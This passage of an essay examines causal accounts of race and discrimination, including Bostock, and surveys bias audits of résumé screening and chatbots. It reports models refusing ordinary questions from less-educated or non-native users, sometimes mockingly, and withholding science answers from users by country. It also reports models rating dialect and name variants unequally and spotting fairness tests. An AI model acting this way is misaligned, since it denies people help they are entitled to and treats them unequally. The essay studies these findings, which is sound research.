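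The modularity argument depends on the thick view of race. If race is only appearance and ancestry, then income, schooling and names are separate things that race may affect, and an analyst can include them all in one model.

Critics of the thick view say it makes race too easy to change. If schools and neighborhoods are part of what makes up a person's race, perhaps a white student could become Black by attending Howard, a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues reply that a feature can be part of a person's race without being enough to change it. They add that thin views have trouble with people who pass as members of another race, and with people whose racial classification changes when they move to another country.

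Others reject social constructionism altogether. The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer has argued that races are overlapping genetic clusters that population geneticists study, although he later accepted that there are several legitimate notions of race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue against the view that sex or race is just a trait. In their example, an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not the special wrong that people condemn in racial or sexual discrimination. If people with attached earlobes were widely encouraged to study humanities and steered away from mathematics, rejecting them would begin to look like discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that being in the earlobe category would then consist of more than having a certain kind of ear, and that the same must be true of sex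 and race if discrimination on those grounds is a distinctive wrong.

The example shows that the wrong in rejecting someone for their ears depends on social facts, but the category may not have to contain those facts. A thin constructionist can say that the ears are the same in both stories, but that rejecting someone for them has a different significance. A model may then treat race as a trait with many effects, and a separate moral theory can explain why decisions based on race are worse than decisions based on ears.

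### Changing what people perceive

Several replies don't dispute the thick view but propose changing something other than race. In 2011 the legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that studies of discrimination examine the effect of perceived race. On this proposal, the decision-maker's belief about a person's race causes the worse treatment in premise 1. An experimenter can change that belief by changing a name or a photograph, without changing the person's actual race.

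This fits many experiments well, since an employer who reads a résumé can respond only to what it conveys. But it ties discrimination to a particular perceiver at a particular moment. Weinberger points out that we can judge whether a hiring committee discriminated without knowing how many people sat on it. Perceived race also can't replace race throughout a causal model. Past discrimination may explain why an applicant has fewer qualifications, but the current employer's perception cannot, because the employer has only just met the applicant.

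Kohler-Hausmann replies that the same problem applies to perceived race. If race has many social constituents, then so does the perception of race. An employer who comes to see a candidate as Black may also see the candidate's schooling and manner differently, so changing perceived race alone is no easier than changing race alone.

### Race as a bundle

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow agree that race has many constituents. In 2016 they described it as a "bundle of sticks" that may include skin color, dialect, neighborhood, wealth, religion and region of ancestry. Nobody can change the whole bundle, but a researcher can change some of the sticks. In terms of the modularity argument, they hold that the model need only allow a change to part of race, not to race as a whole.

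Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, summarize the difficulties that led Sen and Wasow to this view. Researchers can't manipulate race. Nearly everything they might hold constant, such as education or income, comes after race in a person's life and may already be affected by it. And race means different things at different times and to different observers. Sen and Wasow recommend two kinds of study. One exposes decision-makers to a racial cue to see how they react. The other changes one element of race among members of a single racial group to find out how a disparity arises. For example, a researcher might help some Black families move to a different neighborhood and compare them with Black families who stayed.

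Weinberger objects that the metaphor does not explain why experimenters choose the changes they do. When researchers replace "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé, they choose a name that will lead the employer to infer the applicant's race, rather than replacing an arbitrary part of the applicant. A theory of the experiment should account for that choice.

Kohler-Hausmann worries that changing one component of race may alter the others. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who sends employers in one city so many résumés under the name Jamal that the employers change their beliefs about how common the name is among Black residents. The study would then have changed the name's relation to race. This seems a serious problem for a policy that affects a whole population, but a minor one for an experiment with a few hundred applications.

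### Signals of race

In his own proposal, Weinberger rejects a step within premise 3. He accepts that race is socially constructed, but not that it must therefore consist of the features people use to recognize it. For example, a name on a résumé can signal race without being part of it.

He compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Authentic works sell for far more than nearly indistinguishable forgeries, which reflects how societies value art. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original to test the effect of authenticity, but could list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. The difference would reveal an effect of authenticity even though the painting stayed authentic, because forgeries are normally listed that way.

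In general, let *C* be a category, *S* a signal that reliably tracks it and *Y* an outcome. The researcher sets *S* to the value it would have had if *C* had been different, and records what happens to *Y*. This differs from an ordinary intervention, in which the new value of *S* need have nothing to do with *C*. The same idea applies to studies in which nobody alters a signal directly. In 2006 Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the drivers police stopped by day with those they stopped at night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity by day would be evidence that officers were using race to decide whom to stop.

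Kohler-Hausmann tried to show the limits of such tests with an imaginary society of Royals and Non-Royals. Royals wear purple capes, and Non-Royals step off the sidewalk to let them pass. An anthropologist who concluded that capes cause people to step aside would have missed the system of rank. Weinberger agrees, but points out that dressing a Non-Royal in a cape is still a good way to find out whether people on that sidewalk treat Non-Royals worse. The test detects unequal treatment without explaining it or showing why it is wrong.

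Mossé and colleagues reply that the proposal works only if everything that might be a constituent of race, including schooling, wealth and subordination, counts as a mere signal of it. That leaves race as little more than appearance and ancestry, so the proposal amounts to the thin view and does not answer the argument on its own terms. They also doubt that signals are as isolated as the method requires. They cite evidence collected by Hu that a name alone can change how people interpret an applicant's university, hometown and work experience.

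Weinberger describes a case where his method fails. After the first American presidential debate of 2016, some academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, both copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had disliked the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. This result doesn't rule out discrimination against Clinton, because people judge a man's smile differently from a woman's. A better test might have had the male actor smile less, and then perhaps also stand and speak differently. Weinberger thinks that once the list of things to adjust has no clear end, the question of what effect gender had no longer has a clear causal meaning.

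He does not conclude that people should give up asking it. An employer may generally reject a candidate out of personal dislike but not because of race. To tell these cases apart, a court must be able to distinguish changing a candidate's race from changing everything about the candidate. If that distinction never made sense, legal protection against racial discrimination would be seriously undermined.

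### Red and crimson

Mossé and colleagues accept the thick view but still want to treat race itself as a cause. They reject the argument's unstated assumption that all the relevant variables must appear in one model at one level of detail.

Their example is a bird trained to peck at red objects. When it pecks at a crimson one, we can correctly say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. But a single model with separate variables for shade and color would break the modularity rule, because nobody can change an object from red to blue and leave it crimson. The solution is to use two models, a detailed one in which shade causes pecking and a simpler one in which color does. A rule called an alignment, written τ, connects them by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

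The simpler model is a good summary of the detailed one if both give the same answer about what an intervention would do. For every shade *s*, we need

P(peck | do(shade = *s*)) = P(peck | do(color = τ(*s*))),

where "do" marks an intervention. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency, and they call the simpler model a causal abstraction of the detailed one.

Race corresponds to color, and the features that constitute it correspond to shades. A detailed model might contain names, schools, ancestry and neighborhoods, while a simpler model contains race. The alignment maps combinations of these features to races. Changing someone's race then means changing enough features that the alignment maps them to a different race. Race and its constituents still can't change independently, but this no longer matters because they never appear in the same model.

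The consistency condition is itself a demanding invariance requirement. It implies that every shade of red has the same effect on the bird, and that every way of crossing from one racial category to another has the same effect on the outcome. Suppose replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" lowers the chance of an interview by 4 percentage points, while replacing Harvard with Howard lowers it by 1. Each change may be enough to make an applicant more likely to be Black than white, but their effects differ, so race has no single effect on the chance of an interview.

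Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, in which the average effect is close to almost all of the individual effects. Where the individual effects differ a lot, somebody has to choose how to weight them when combining them, and that choice will depend on a view about what makes discrimination wrong. Mossé and colleagues regard whether race passes even the approximate test as largely an empirical question, and they leave it open.

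Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still object that discrimination calls for a constitutive explanation instead of a causal one. Kohler-Hausmann holds that an act is discriminatory because of how it engages the meanings that make up a category, much as a glass is fragile because of its molecular structure. Mossé and colleagues reply that this confuses two causal questions. They use the example of Oona, who is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One question is whether she could watch it if she were an adult. The other is whether she could watch it if childhood were different, for example if it did not involve parents supervising what children watch. For race, the questions are whether this applicant would have received the loan as a member of another race, and whether the applicant would have received it if race did not have its present social meaning. A lender can at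 least try to answer the first question by comparing applications, but the second is about a different society, which no change to an application can represent.

### Doubts that race is one cause

Some philosophers suspect that race will fail the consistency test. Mossé and colleagues discuss Alexander Tolbert, who thinks it reasonable to withhold judgment on whether race is a cause. His doubts are about evidence, so they do not depend on the modularity argument.

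One doubt is that race may be an ambiguous variable. The standard example of such a variable is total cholesterol, which combines a kind that raises the risk of heart disease with a kind associated with lower risk. We can't say what happens when the total rises unless we know which kind increased. Similarly, the category "Black" in American income statistics includes recent immigrants from Nigeria, many of them highly educated, as well as people whose ancestors were enslaved in the United States. A single figure for the effect of being Black on income would combine people with very different histories.

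The other is about overlap. To separate the effect of race from the effect of wealth, researchers need to observe people of each race at each level of wealth. The more severely a society discriminates, the fewer people there are in some of these groups. If a society kept one race out of every well-paid job, researchers would have no well-paid members of that race to compare with those of other races. So the effects of race are hardest to measure in the societies where they are probably largest.

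A single number for the effect of race can still be useful, despite these good reasons to distrust it. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race*, a conference paper by researchers at Columbia University and the London School of Economics, defends such estimates as a possible starting point for studying the mechanisms of racism, which policies can then act on. An estimate can serve this purpose even if it averages over several causes.

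### Leaving race as it is

Another response is to hold the person's race fixed and ask what else would explain a different decision, as Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) do in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*. Loftus also co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, which relied on the kind of intervention on race that this approach avoids. In their view, a causal test for discrimination does not have to change race, so their approach does not need race to be modular.

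It uses backtracking counterfactuals, which work backward from a different result to the starting conditions that could have produced it. For example, if a plant had been taller, perhaps it would have had more rain. This method keeps every equation, whereas an intervention overrides one.

In their main illustration, *A* is 1 for members of a majority group and 0 for everyone else, and *Q* is 1 for qualified applicants. An employer hires anyone who is in the majority or is qualified:

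*Ŷ* = 1 if *A* = 1 or *Q* = 1, and *Ŷ* = 0 otherwise.

Suppose half of each group is qualified, and an employer hires every majority applicant but hires minority applicants only if they are qualified. A minority applicant is then qualified in all the starting conditions under which they get the job while remaining in the minority. A majority applicant is qualified in only half of the conditions under which they get the job while remaining in the majority. This difference shows, without changing anyone's group, that the two groups have different opportunities to get the job. If the employer hired on qualifications alone, the share would be 100 percent for both groups.

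Bynum and colleagues turn this into a requirement. They choose a set of features, *O*, that represent a person's opportunities, such as qualifications. For any two groups *g* and *g*′ and any decision *y*, they require that

P(*O* | *Ŷ* = *y*, *g*) = P(*O* | *Ŷ* = *y*, *g*′),

where both sides range over the imagined starting conditions. In words, the routes to each decision should look the same for both groups. A related requirement compares how much effort people in each group would need to change their result.

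Whether a model meets the requirement depends largely on the choice of *O*. In one hiring simulation, older and younger applicants scored differently on one qualification because of circumstances related to age. When *O* included that qualification, none of the models that Bynum and colleagues tested met the individual version of the requirement. They add that even choosing at random would not remove the imbalance, because it arose before anyone applied. If they judged the imbalance acceptable and left the qualification out of *O*, models that ignored both the qualification and the age-related circumstances could easily comply. They found the same pattern in the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used. With entrance test scores in *O*, none of four predictors complied, including a random one and one that satisfied ordinary counterfactual fairness.

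A thick constructionist may also doubt that the method avoids the problem entirely. The method does not intervene on race, but its models still treat race and qualifications as separate variables, so one can vary while the other stays fixed. If unequal access to qualifications is part of what race is, then imagining a minority group with the majority's qualifications raises some of the same difficulties as imagining Catholics without Mass.

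Bynum and colleagues (2021) go further and remove race from the causal model. They use race only to sort people into groups, measure the gap between the groups and look for a policy that would narrow it, such as recruiting at different career fairs. Their method requires no definition of race beyond who belongs to which group. But it can't show whether race affected the decision to reject a particular applicant.

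### What has to change along with the attribute

None of these methods determines which features should change when an attribute changes. Weinberger must decide what counts as a signal, Mossé and colleagues must specify an alignment, and Bynum and colleagues must choose what counts as opportunity. The United States Supreme Court faced the same decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020).

Gerald Bostock lost his job because he was gay. The Supreme Court had to decide whether he was protected by the federal law that forbids employers to discriminate because of sex. The majority applied a test in which judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". They reasoned that a woman attracted to men would have kept the job, so Bostock's sex made the difference. The dissenters replied that a woman attracted to women would also have lost the job, so his sex made no difference.

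The table gives the decisions of an employer who dismisses gay and lesbian employees.

| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Dismissed | Kept |
| Woman | Kept | Dismissed |

The majority compared the two people in the left-hand column. It held fixed the sex of the people the employee was attracted to, so the employee's orientation changed from gay to straight. The dissenters compared the two people the employer dismissed. They held orientation fixed, so the sex of the people the employee was attracted to changed from male to female. Each side could claim to have changed only the employee's sex. But a person's sex and the sex of those they are attracted to together determine whether they are gay or straight, so nobody can change a person's sex without changing either their orientation or the sex of those they are attracted to. This failure of modularity follows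 from the definitions, and it arises even for someone who thinks sex is purely biological.

An employer can pass either test while failing the other. The employer in the table fails the majority's test and passes the dissenters'. An employer who dismissed everyone attracted to men, whether gay men or straight women, would do the reverse. Only an employer who treated all four kinds of people the same would pass both.

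Mossé and colleagues describe another model, in which gender has four values: conforming and nonconforming men, and conforming and nonconforming women. Having a partner of the same sex counts as nonconforming. The natural comparison is then between the two men in the table, whom the employer also treats differently. Choosing this model means accepting that penalties for breaking gender norms are part of what gender is. Weinberger likewise thinks that facts about the individual employee can't settle the case. He thinks the answer depends on whether sexual orientation belongs to the social category of sex, and on why the law prohibits sex discrimination.

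Clothing raises the same problem. Suppose researchers send a man and a woman to job interviews with similar résumés and rehearsed answers. Both actors wear makeup and skirts, to hold everything but gender constant. Kohler-Hausmann considers such a test faulty because an employer will see a conventionally dressed woman and an unconventionally dressed man. She thinks the clothes should change with the actor's gender.

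But the researchers might have a good reason to keep the skirts. If they want to know whether employers penalize men who break norms of dress, a man in a skirt and a woman in a skirt are the right pair. Mossé and colleagues use this example to separate deciding whether clothing is part of gender from deciding which people ought to receive the same treatment. Researchers may believe that clothing is part of gender and still hold it constant, because they think an employer should treat these two applicants alike.

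Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reach a similar position in a later paper, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024). They argue that any test for discrimination rests on a sociological theory of what race is and a moral theory of what treatment is fair given what race is, and that researchers have rarely stated either one. They do not think such testing is impossible or misguided. Their claim is much weaker than the conclusion of the modularity argument, and Mossé and colleagues could accept most of it. Both sides then agree that a causal model does not determine which comparison its user should make.

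Anyone writing the pairs of inputs for an invariance requirement therefore first needs a theory of the attribute being changed. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I'm a woman, and my husband wants me to quit my job." If a tester changes only "woman" to "man", the message comes from a man with a husband. If the tester also changes "husband" to "wife", it comes from a man who, like the original user, is married to someone of the opposite sex. These are the two comparisons from *Bostock*, and a chatbot's response could stay the same under one but change under the other.

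One cautious approach is to require the same behavior under every plausible pairing. This is reasonable for the employer in *Bostock*, who can ignore both sex and orientation. It works badly for the lender, because no income cutoff passes both the input swap and the counterfactual test, so the lender has to decide whether a pairing should change income along with race.

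## What changing a name or a word tests

People who test an employer or a chatbot for bias edit a document and compare the responses. They might replace the name on a résumé, rewrite a sentence in another dialect or add a line about the user, but they don't change anyone's race. Social scientists have long tested employers this way through correspondence audits, in which they send out fictitious written applications and compare how employers respond to applicants from different groups. Testers of language models have adopted the method and face several of the same difficulties.

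### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

The best-known audit is by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 résumés. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. The researchers randomly chose one of the stronger and one of the weaker résumés to have distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and gave the others distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They took first names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that people surveyed in Chicago did not reliably recognize as Black.

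Employers called back 9.65 percent of applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names, so a white name raised the callback rate by about 50 percent, as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names.

The researchers randomized names rather than race. They note that their results strictly concern the "racial soundingness" of names, and that many Black Americans do not have names like these. Because they assigned the names at random, the two sets of résumés were equally good on average, so the gap between their average results must come from the names. But no employer received the same résumé under two names, so the audit can't show how any one employer would have treated the same applicant under a different name.

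A tester can submit the same résumé to a language model twice, in separate conversations, without the first decision affecting the second. This makes a correspondence audit a direct test of invariance for individual decisions.

### Models that screen résumés

The largest recent audit of this kind, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), gave 14 models real advertisements for entry-level jobs, with pairs of invented candidates who differed only in their names. Each model had to say "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. There were 24,024 pairs per model for race, and 48,048 pairs for sex in 13 of the models.

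The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points. For comparison, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction in a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no statistically significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favored women. The table gives the results for five models, in percentage points.

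| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | White names, by 2.12 | Men, by 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, by 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black names, by 1.04 | Women, by 2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black names, by 0.67 | Women, by 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that training after 2023 pushed models toward candidates from groups that employers have historically disfavored, and later toward neutrality. This is plausible, but only one of their models dates from 2023, and they did not compare models before and after this training.

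These gaps are averages, and they understate how often a name changed the decision. Llama 3.1 8B favored Black names by 3.01 points, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, 15 percent of the total. Roughly 2,180 of those decisions favored the Black name and 1,460 the white one, so most of them canceled out in the average. Every later model, including the four with no clear racial gap, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs. A model can therefore treat the two groups equally on average even though the name changes the decision in hundreds of individual cases. Fawkes and Evans described the same possibility for a lender whose approval rates match. Nobody could observe it in the lender's case, but a tester can observe it here by counting the pairs with different answers.

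Some of those splits may have nothing to do with race. A model might react to one particular surname, or give slightly different answers to identical requests even on settings meant to prevent this. Swapping one white name for another would show how many decisions change even when the implied race stays the same.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) includes comparisons of that kind. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five newer models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3). The models rated job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 between-group comparisons planned in advance was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

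In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models chose Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than white ones, with a margin of error from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. This rules out an average preference for Black names as large as the one-point gap Gao and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V3.1. The two audits used mostly different models, so their results need not conflict. Vohra and Ravikiran also used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, and their rankings of borrowers and patients were too imprecise to exclude a small penalty.

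Results from earlier audits conflicted even more. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes two of them. One used 42 prompt templates and found that Black women received the least favorable advice, while the other used 750,000 prompts and found that hiring and salary recommendations favored the names of white women. Such audits differ in their models, names, tasks and measures, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflict.

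Vohra and Ravikiran found one explanation in their own data. In the hiring tests where they reworded the instructions, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications, so applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the rewording fell to 0.01.

### Tests that the model can recognize

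The audit of five models also shows that passing a test can reveal little about a system. When the researchers presented four applications side by side that differed in only one detail (the name, a hobby or a neighborhood), the models ranked them as equal every time. When asked afterward what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time.

A tie between identical texts is reasonable, and may only mean that the model noticed they were identical. It is weak evidence of how the model would rank four applicants with different careers, which is what an employer would ask it to do. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore built a disguised version in which the applications varied in quality, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level. The models' output identified this as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2 percent of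 the time. The rankings still showed no detectable racial preference, but being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect.

In a disguised ranking, no two applications are the same apart from the name, so the researchers can no longer check individual decisions directly. They have to go back to comparing averages, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did.

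### Labels and dialect

Some testers state the attribute outright, for example by describing an applicant as a woman. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) varied the demographic details in 70 hypothetical decisions. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a 34 percent advantage for women. The figure refers to odds, so an applicant with a 50 percent chance of a favorable decision as a man would have had about a 57 percent chance as a woman.

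A label is easy to change without changing anything else, but it also makes the purpose of the test easy to guess. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared labels with a less obvious cue, dialect. They adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge the same message in two accents or dialects. The models read tweets in African American English and versions of them in standard American English, then described the people who wrote them.

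*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested the writer's race. The difference was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained on human feedback. A developer who tested those models only with prompts that named the group would have concluded that they had little prejudice against Black people, or even a preference for them.

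More recent models still react to dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and more aggressive. The gap grew when the models were given both versions together. It also grew when the prompt named the dialect, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten models on judgments relevant to housing. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall.

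Dialect pairs are harder to construct than name pairs because the tester has to rewrite the whole text. In the data that Kondapally and colleagues used, crowd workers had translated tweets into standard English. If a translation came out more formal than the original, a higher sophistication score might reflect that formality. Formality is a less convincing explanation for higher intelligence scores, since both versions make the same point.

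These results are compatible with those of Vohra and Ravikiran. A model can rate a résumé the same with or without the name "Jamal" at the top and still rate someone who writes in African American English less favorably. So passing a test that uses one signal of race is weak evidence that the model would pass tests using others.

### When the user is the one who changes

In the tests described so far, the model judges a third person. Chatbots more often help the person who is typing, and they may know that person's name from a previous conversation. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the user's name affects the replies. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as though the user had a different name. Their data included 1.1 million private prompts, and they compared six models on 66 common tasks.

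Replies vary by chance, so a single difference proves little. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time whatever the name, then in a quarter of pairs a woman will get the education projects and a man the engineering ones. In another quarter the reverse will happen. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

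net rate = P(harmful stereotype) − P(the same stereotype reversed).

In this example the net rate is zero. The language model that judged the pairs was not shown which reply had gone to which user, because it otherwise labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype.

Over random English prompts, the rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent in every model, and the researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the replies. The rate was higher on some tasks. It exceeded 2 percent when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a story, while the other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. The judging model's ratings matched human ratings well for gender but less well for race, so the low rates for racial stereotypes are less certain.

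This test isolates the effect of a stored name very well, but as Eloundou and colleagues point out, it misses any bias connected to what people ask about or how they write. If women tend to phrase medical questions differently from men, and ChatGPT answers that phrasing less fully, women will get worse answers. Swapping the name will not reveal this, because both versions of the prompt have the same phrasing.

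In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) changed much more than a name. They put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions (1,000 on science and 817 on common misconceptions) and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. The correct answers do not depend on who is asking, so a drop in accuracy is clearly a fault.

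All three models tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) were less accurate on questions about misconceptions when the user's biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker, and accuracy fell most when both were true. Claude refused to answer users with both traits almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. The researchers judged 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. Claude also declined to tell some less educated users from Iran or Russia about nuclear power or anatomy.

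Those models are now old, and the prompts were unusual, since few people write a paragraph about life in their small village before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects.

### What else a name tells the reader

A name can suggest a person's class and age as well as race. To check whether class explained their results, Bertrand and Mullainathan found out what percentage of mothers of children with each name had finished high school. The average was 92 percent for the white women's names and 61 percent for the Black women's names. But within each group, names from more educated families did not get more callbacks. Among Black men's names, for example, Rasheed had a callback rate of 3.0 percent and Leroy 9.4 percent, although 77 percent of Rasheeds' mothers had finished high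 school, compared with 53 percent of Leroys' mothers.

This is evidence against the idea that employers were responding only to class, but it isn't conclusive. Each group had nine names, and each man's name appeared on only about 70 résumés. Employers might also assume that anyone with a distinctively Black name grew up poor, without knowing which of those names are more common in educated families. The comparison within groups could not detect that.

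Age has received less attention. The first names in the 2004 audit came from birth records for 1974 to 1979, and Gao and colleagues drew on the same lists. People born in those years are now around 50, older than most applicants for entry-level jobs. This would bias the comparison only if the names on one list sounded older than those on the other.

Researchers could try to solve these problems by choosing better names or stating each applicant's background, but Kohler-Hausmann worries that readers interpret the same information differently depending on race. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, she and Hu cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. In their own example, a prosecutor reads files on a Black suspect and a white suspect, neither with any previous arrests. A prosecutor who knows that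 police arrest Black people more often may find the Black suspect's clean record more surprising, and so learn something different about each suspect from the same entry.

Matching more details can even make two people less alike. Suppose the files also show that police arrested both suspects in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighborhood in Brooklyn. The prosecutor may assume the Black suspect lives there but wonder why the white suspect was there.

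Swaps can also produce descriptions that fit very few real people. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* quotes a passage in which Hu imagines Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at Pomona High School in California, and asks who his white counterpart is. It could be Greg with the same grades at the same school, Greg with a 3.9 to allow for the gap between Black and white students there, or Greg with a 3.82 at a whiter school nearby. A résumé audit always uses the first Greg. A reader of the post looked up Pomona High School and found that only 1.3 percent of its students were white, so the first Greg would be rare, and an employer who knew the school might wonder about him.

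If a language model's training data contained few people like this Greg, its answer might also change because the combination is rare, rather than because of race. The tester could check whether other rare combinations that have nothing to do with race have the same effect.

### Short tests and ordinary use

Many tests of bias use single sentences instead of whole documents. In one, the tester gives a model the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asks who "he" is. The tester then replaces "he" with "she" and checks whether the model is less likely to answer "the physician". The test is easy to run and score, but few users ask questions like that.

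In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined whether three short tests of this kind predict what models do in more realistic tasks. They had seven models write bedtime stories about children who grow up to have various occupations, profiles of imaginary customers, and exercises for English learners. They measured how closely the characters' genders followed stereotypes about their jobs. A developer who used the short tests to choose the least biased model would have picked the least biased one for the realistic tasks no more often than by choosing at random.

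Results on one realistic task mostly didn't predict results on another, either. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still write stereotyped customer profiles. With only seven models and one kind of bias, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. But the result is a good reason to test a model on the task it will perform, rather than treat a low score on a general test as a property of the model.

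This also limits what the hiring audits show. Gao and colleagues asked for a single word about a short, structured profile, but a company might give a model a full résumé and ask for a written assessment. Changing the name on a full résumé may leave other clues to race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work in which nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés after researchers had removed the identifying details. If a model infers from a college or a volunteer job that an applicant is Black, it may mark the applicant down equally under the names "Greg" and "Jamal".

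### Unequal treatment without a theory of race

A failed audit is easier to interpret than a passed one. Bertrand and Mullainathan consider an employer who ignores names, ranks the résumés by quality and calls everyone above some cutoff. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, equal shares of the résumés with Black names and with white names will be above the cutoff, apart from chance. This is true wherever the employer sets the cutoff and however many other people apply. A gap in callbacks too large to be chance therefore shows that employers were not ignoring names.

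The argument doesn't depend on whether race is ancestry, appearance or social position, or on whether anyone could change it. It resembles Weinberger's point that a cape can reveal how people treat Non-Royals, whatever makes someone a Non-Royal. Commenters on *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* defended audits similarly, arguing that an audit tests only whether an employer would have acted differently on the information it had.

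Some employers might have noticed race without meaning to exclude anyone. If a company wanted to interview a fixed number of Black applicants and already had plenty, it would call back fewer of the additional ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan doubt this explanation because the gap was just as large for managerial jobs, for which fewer Black people apply.

Class is a harder case because American law forbids employers to discriminate by race but generally allows them to discriminate by class. If employers turned Lakisha down because they assumed she was poor, the audit would still have found unequal treatment, and most people would still think it unfair to reject someone for her name. But a lawyer who wants to use the audit in court needs to know more about what the name conveyed than an applicant who only wants to know whether the employer judged her by her work.

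Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not dispute the conclusions of most such audits, but calling a gap in responses discrimination also requires the moral judgment that the two applicants should have received the same response. Nearly everyone accepts that judgment for the audits of the early 2000s. It is more contentious for the models that favor Black names, and an audit can't settle whether that preference is a mistake because it measures only the preference's size. Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair. Someone who thinks that Black applicants had to overcome more to get the same qualifications could reply that a model that ranks them slightly higher is evaluating their résumés correctly, much as Rule 2 added 10,000 dollars to some applicants' incomes to offset discrimination.

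## Separating race from legitimate grounds for a decision

In fall 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.2 percent of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 34.6 percent of the 4,321 women. When the statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues studied the records in 1975, they found no significant difference between the sexes within individual departments.

Such a gap can arise even if every department ignores sex. Suppose one department admits 60 percent of its applicants and another admits 20 percent. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the first, and everyone else applies to the second, the university will admit 52 men and 28 women.

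Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of discrimination, and attributed the overall gap to biases in society. In doing so, they treated an applicant's choice of department as a legitimate ground for the decision. This is hard to dispute if the complaint is against one committee, since mathematicians can't admit people who applied to study English. But the university decides how many places each department has. If it pays for many places in the subjects men tend to choose and few in the subjects women tend to choose, it can't so easily defend itself by saying women applied to competitive departments.

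### What the Berkeley records can show

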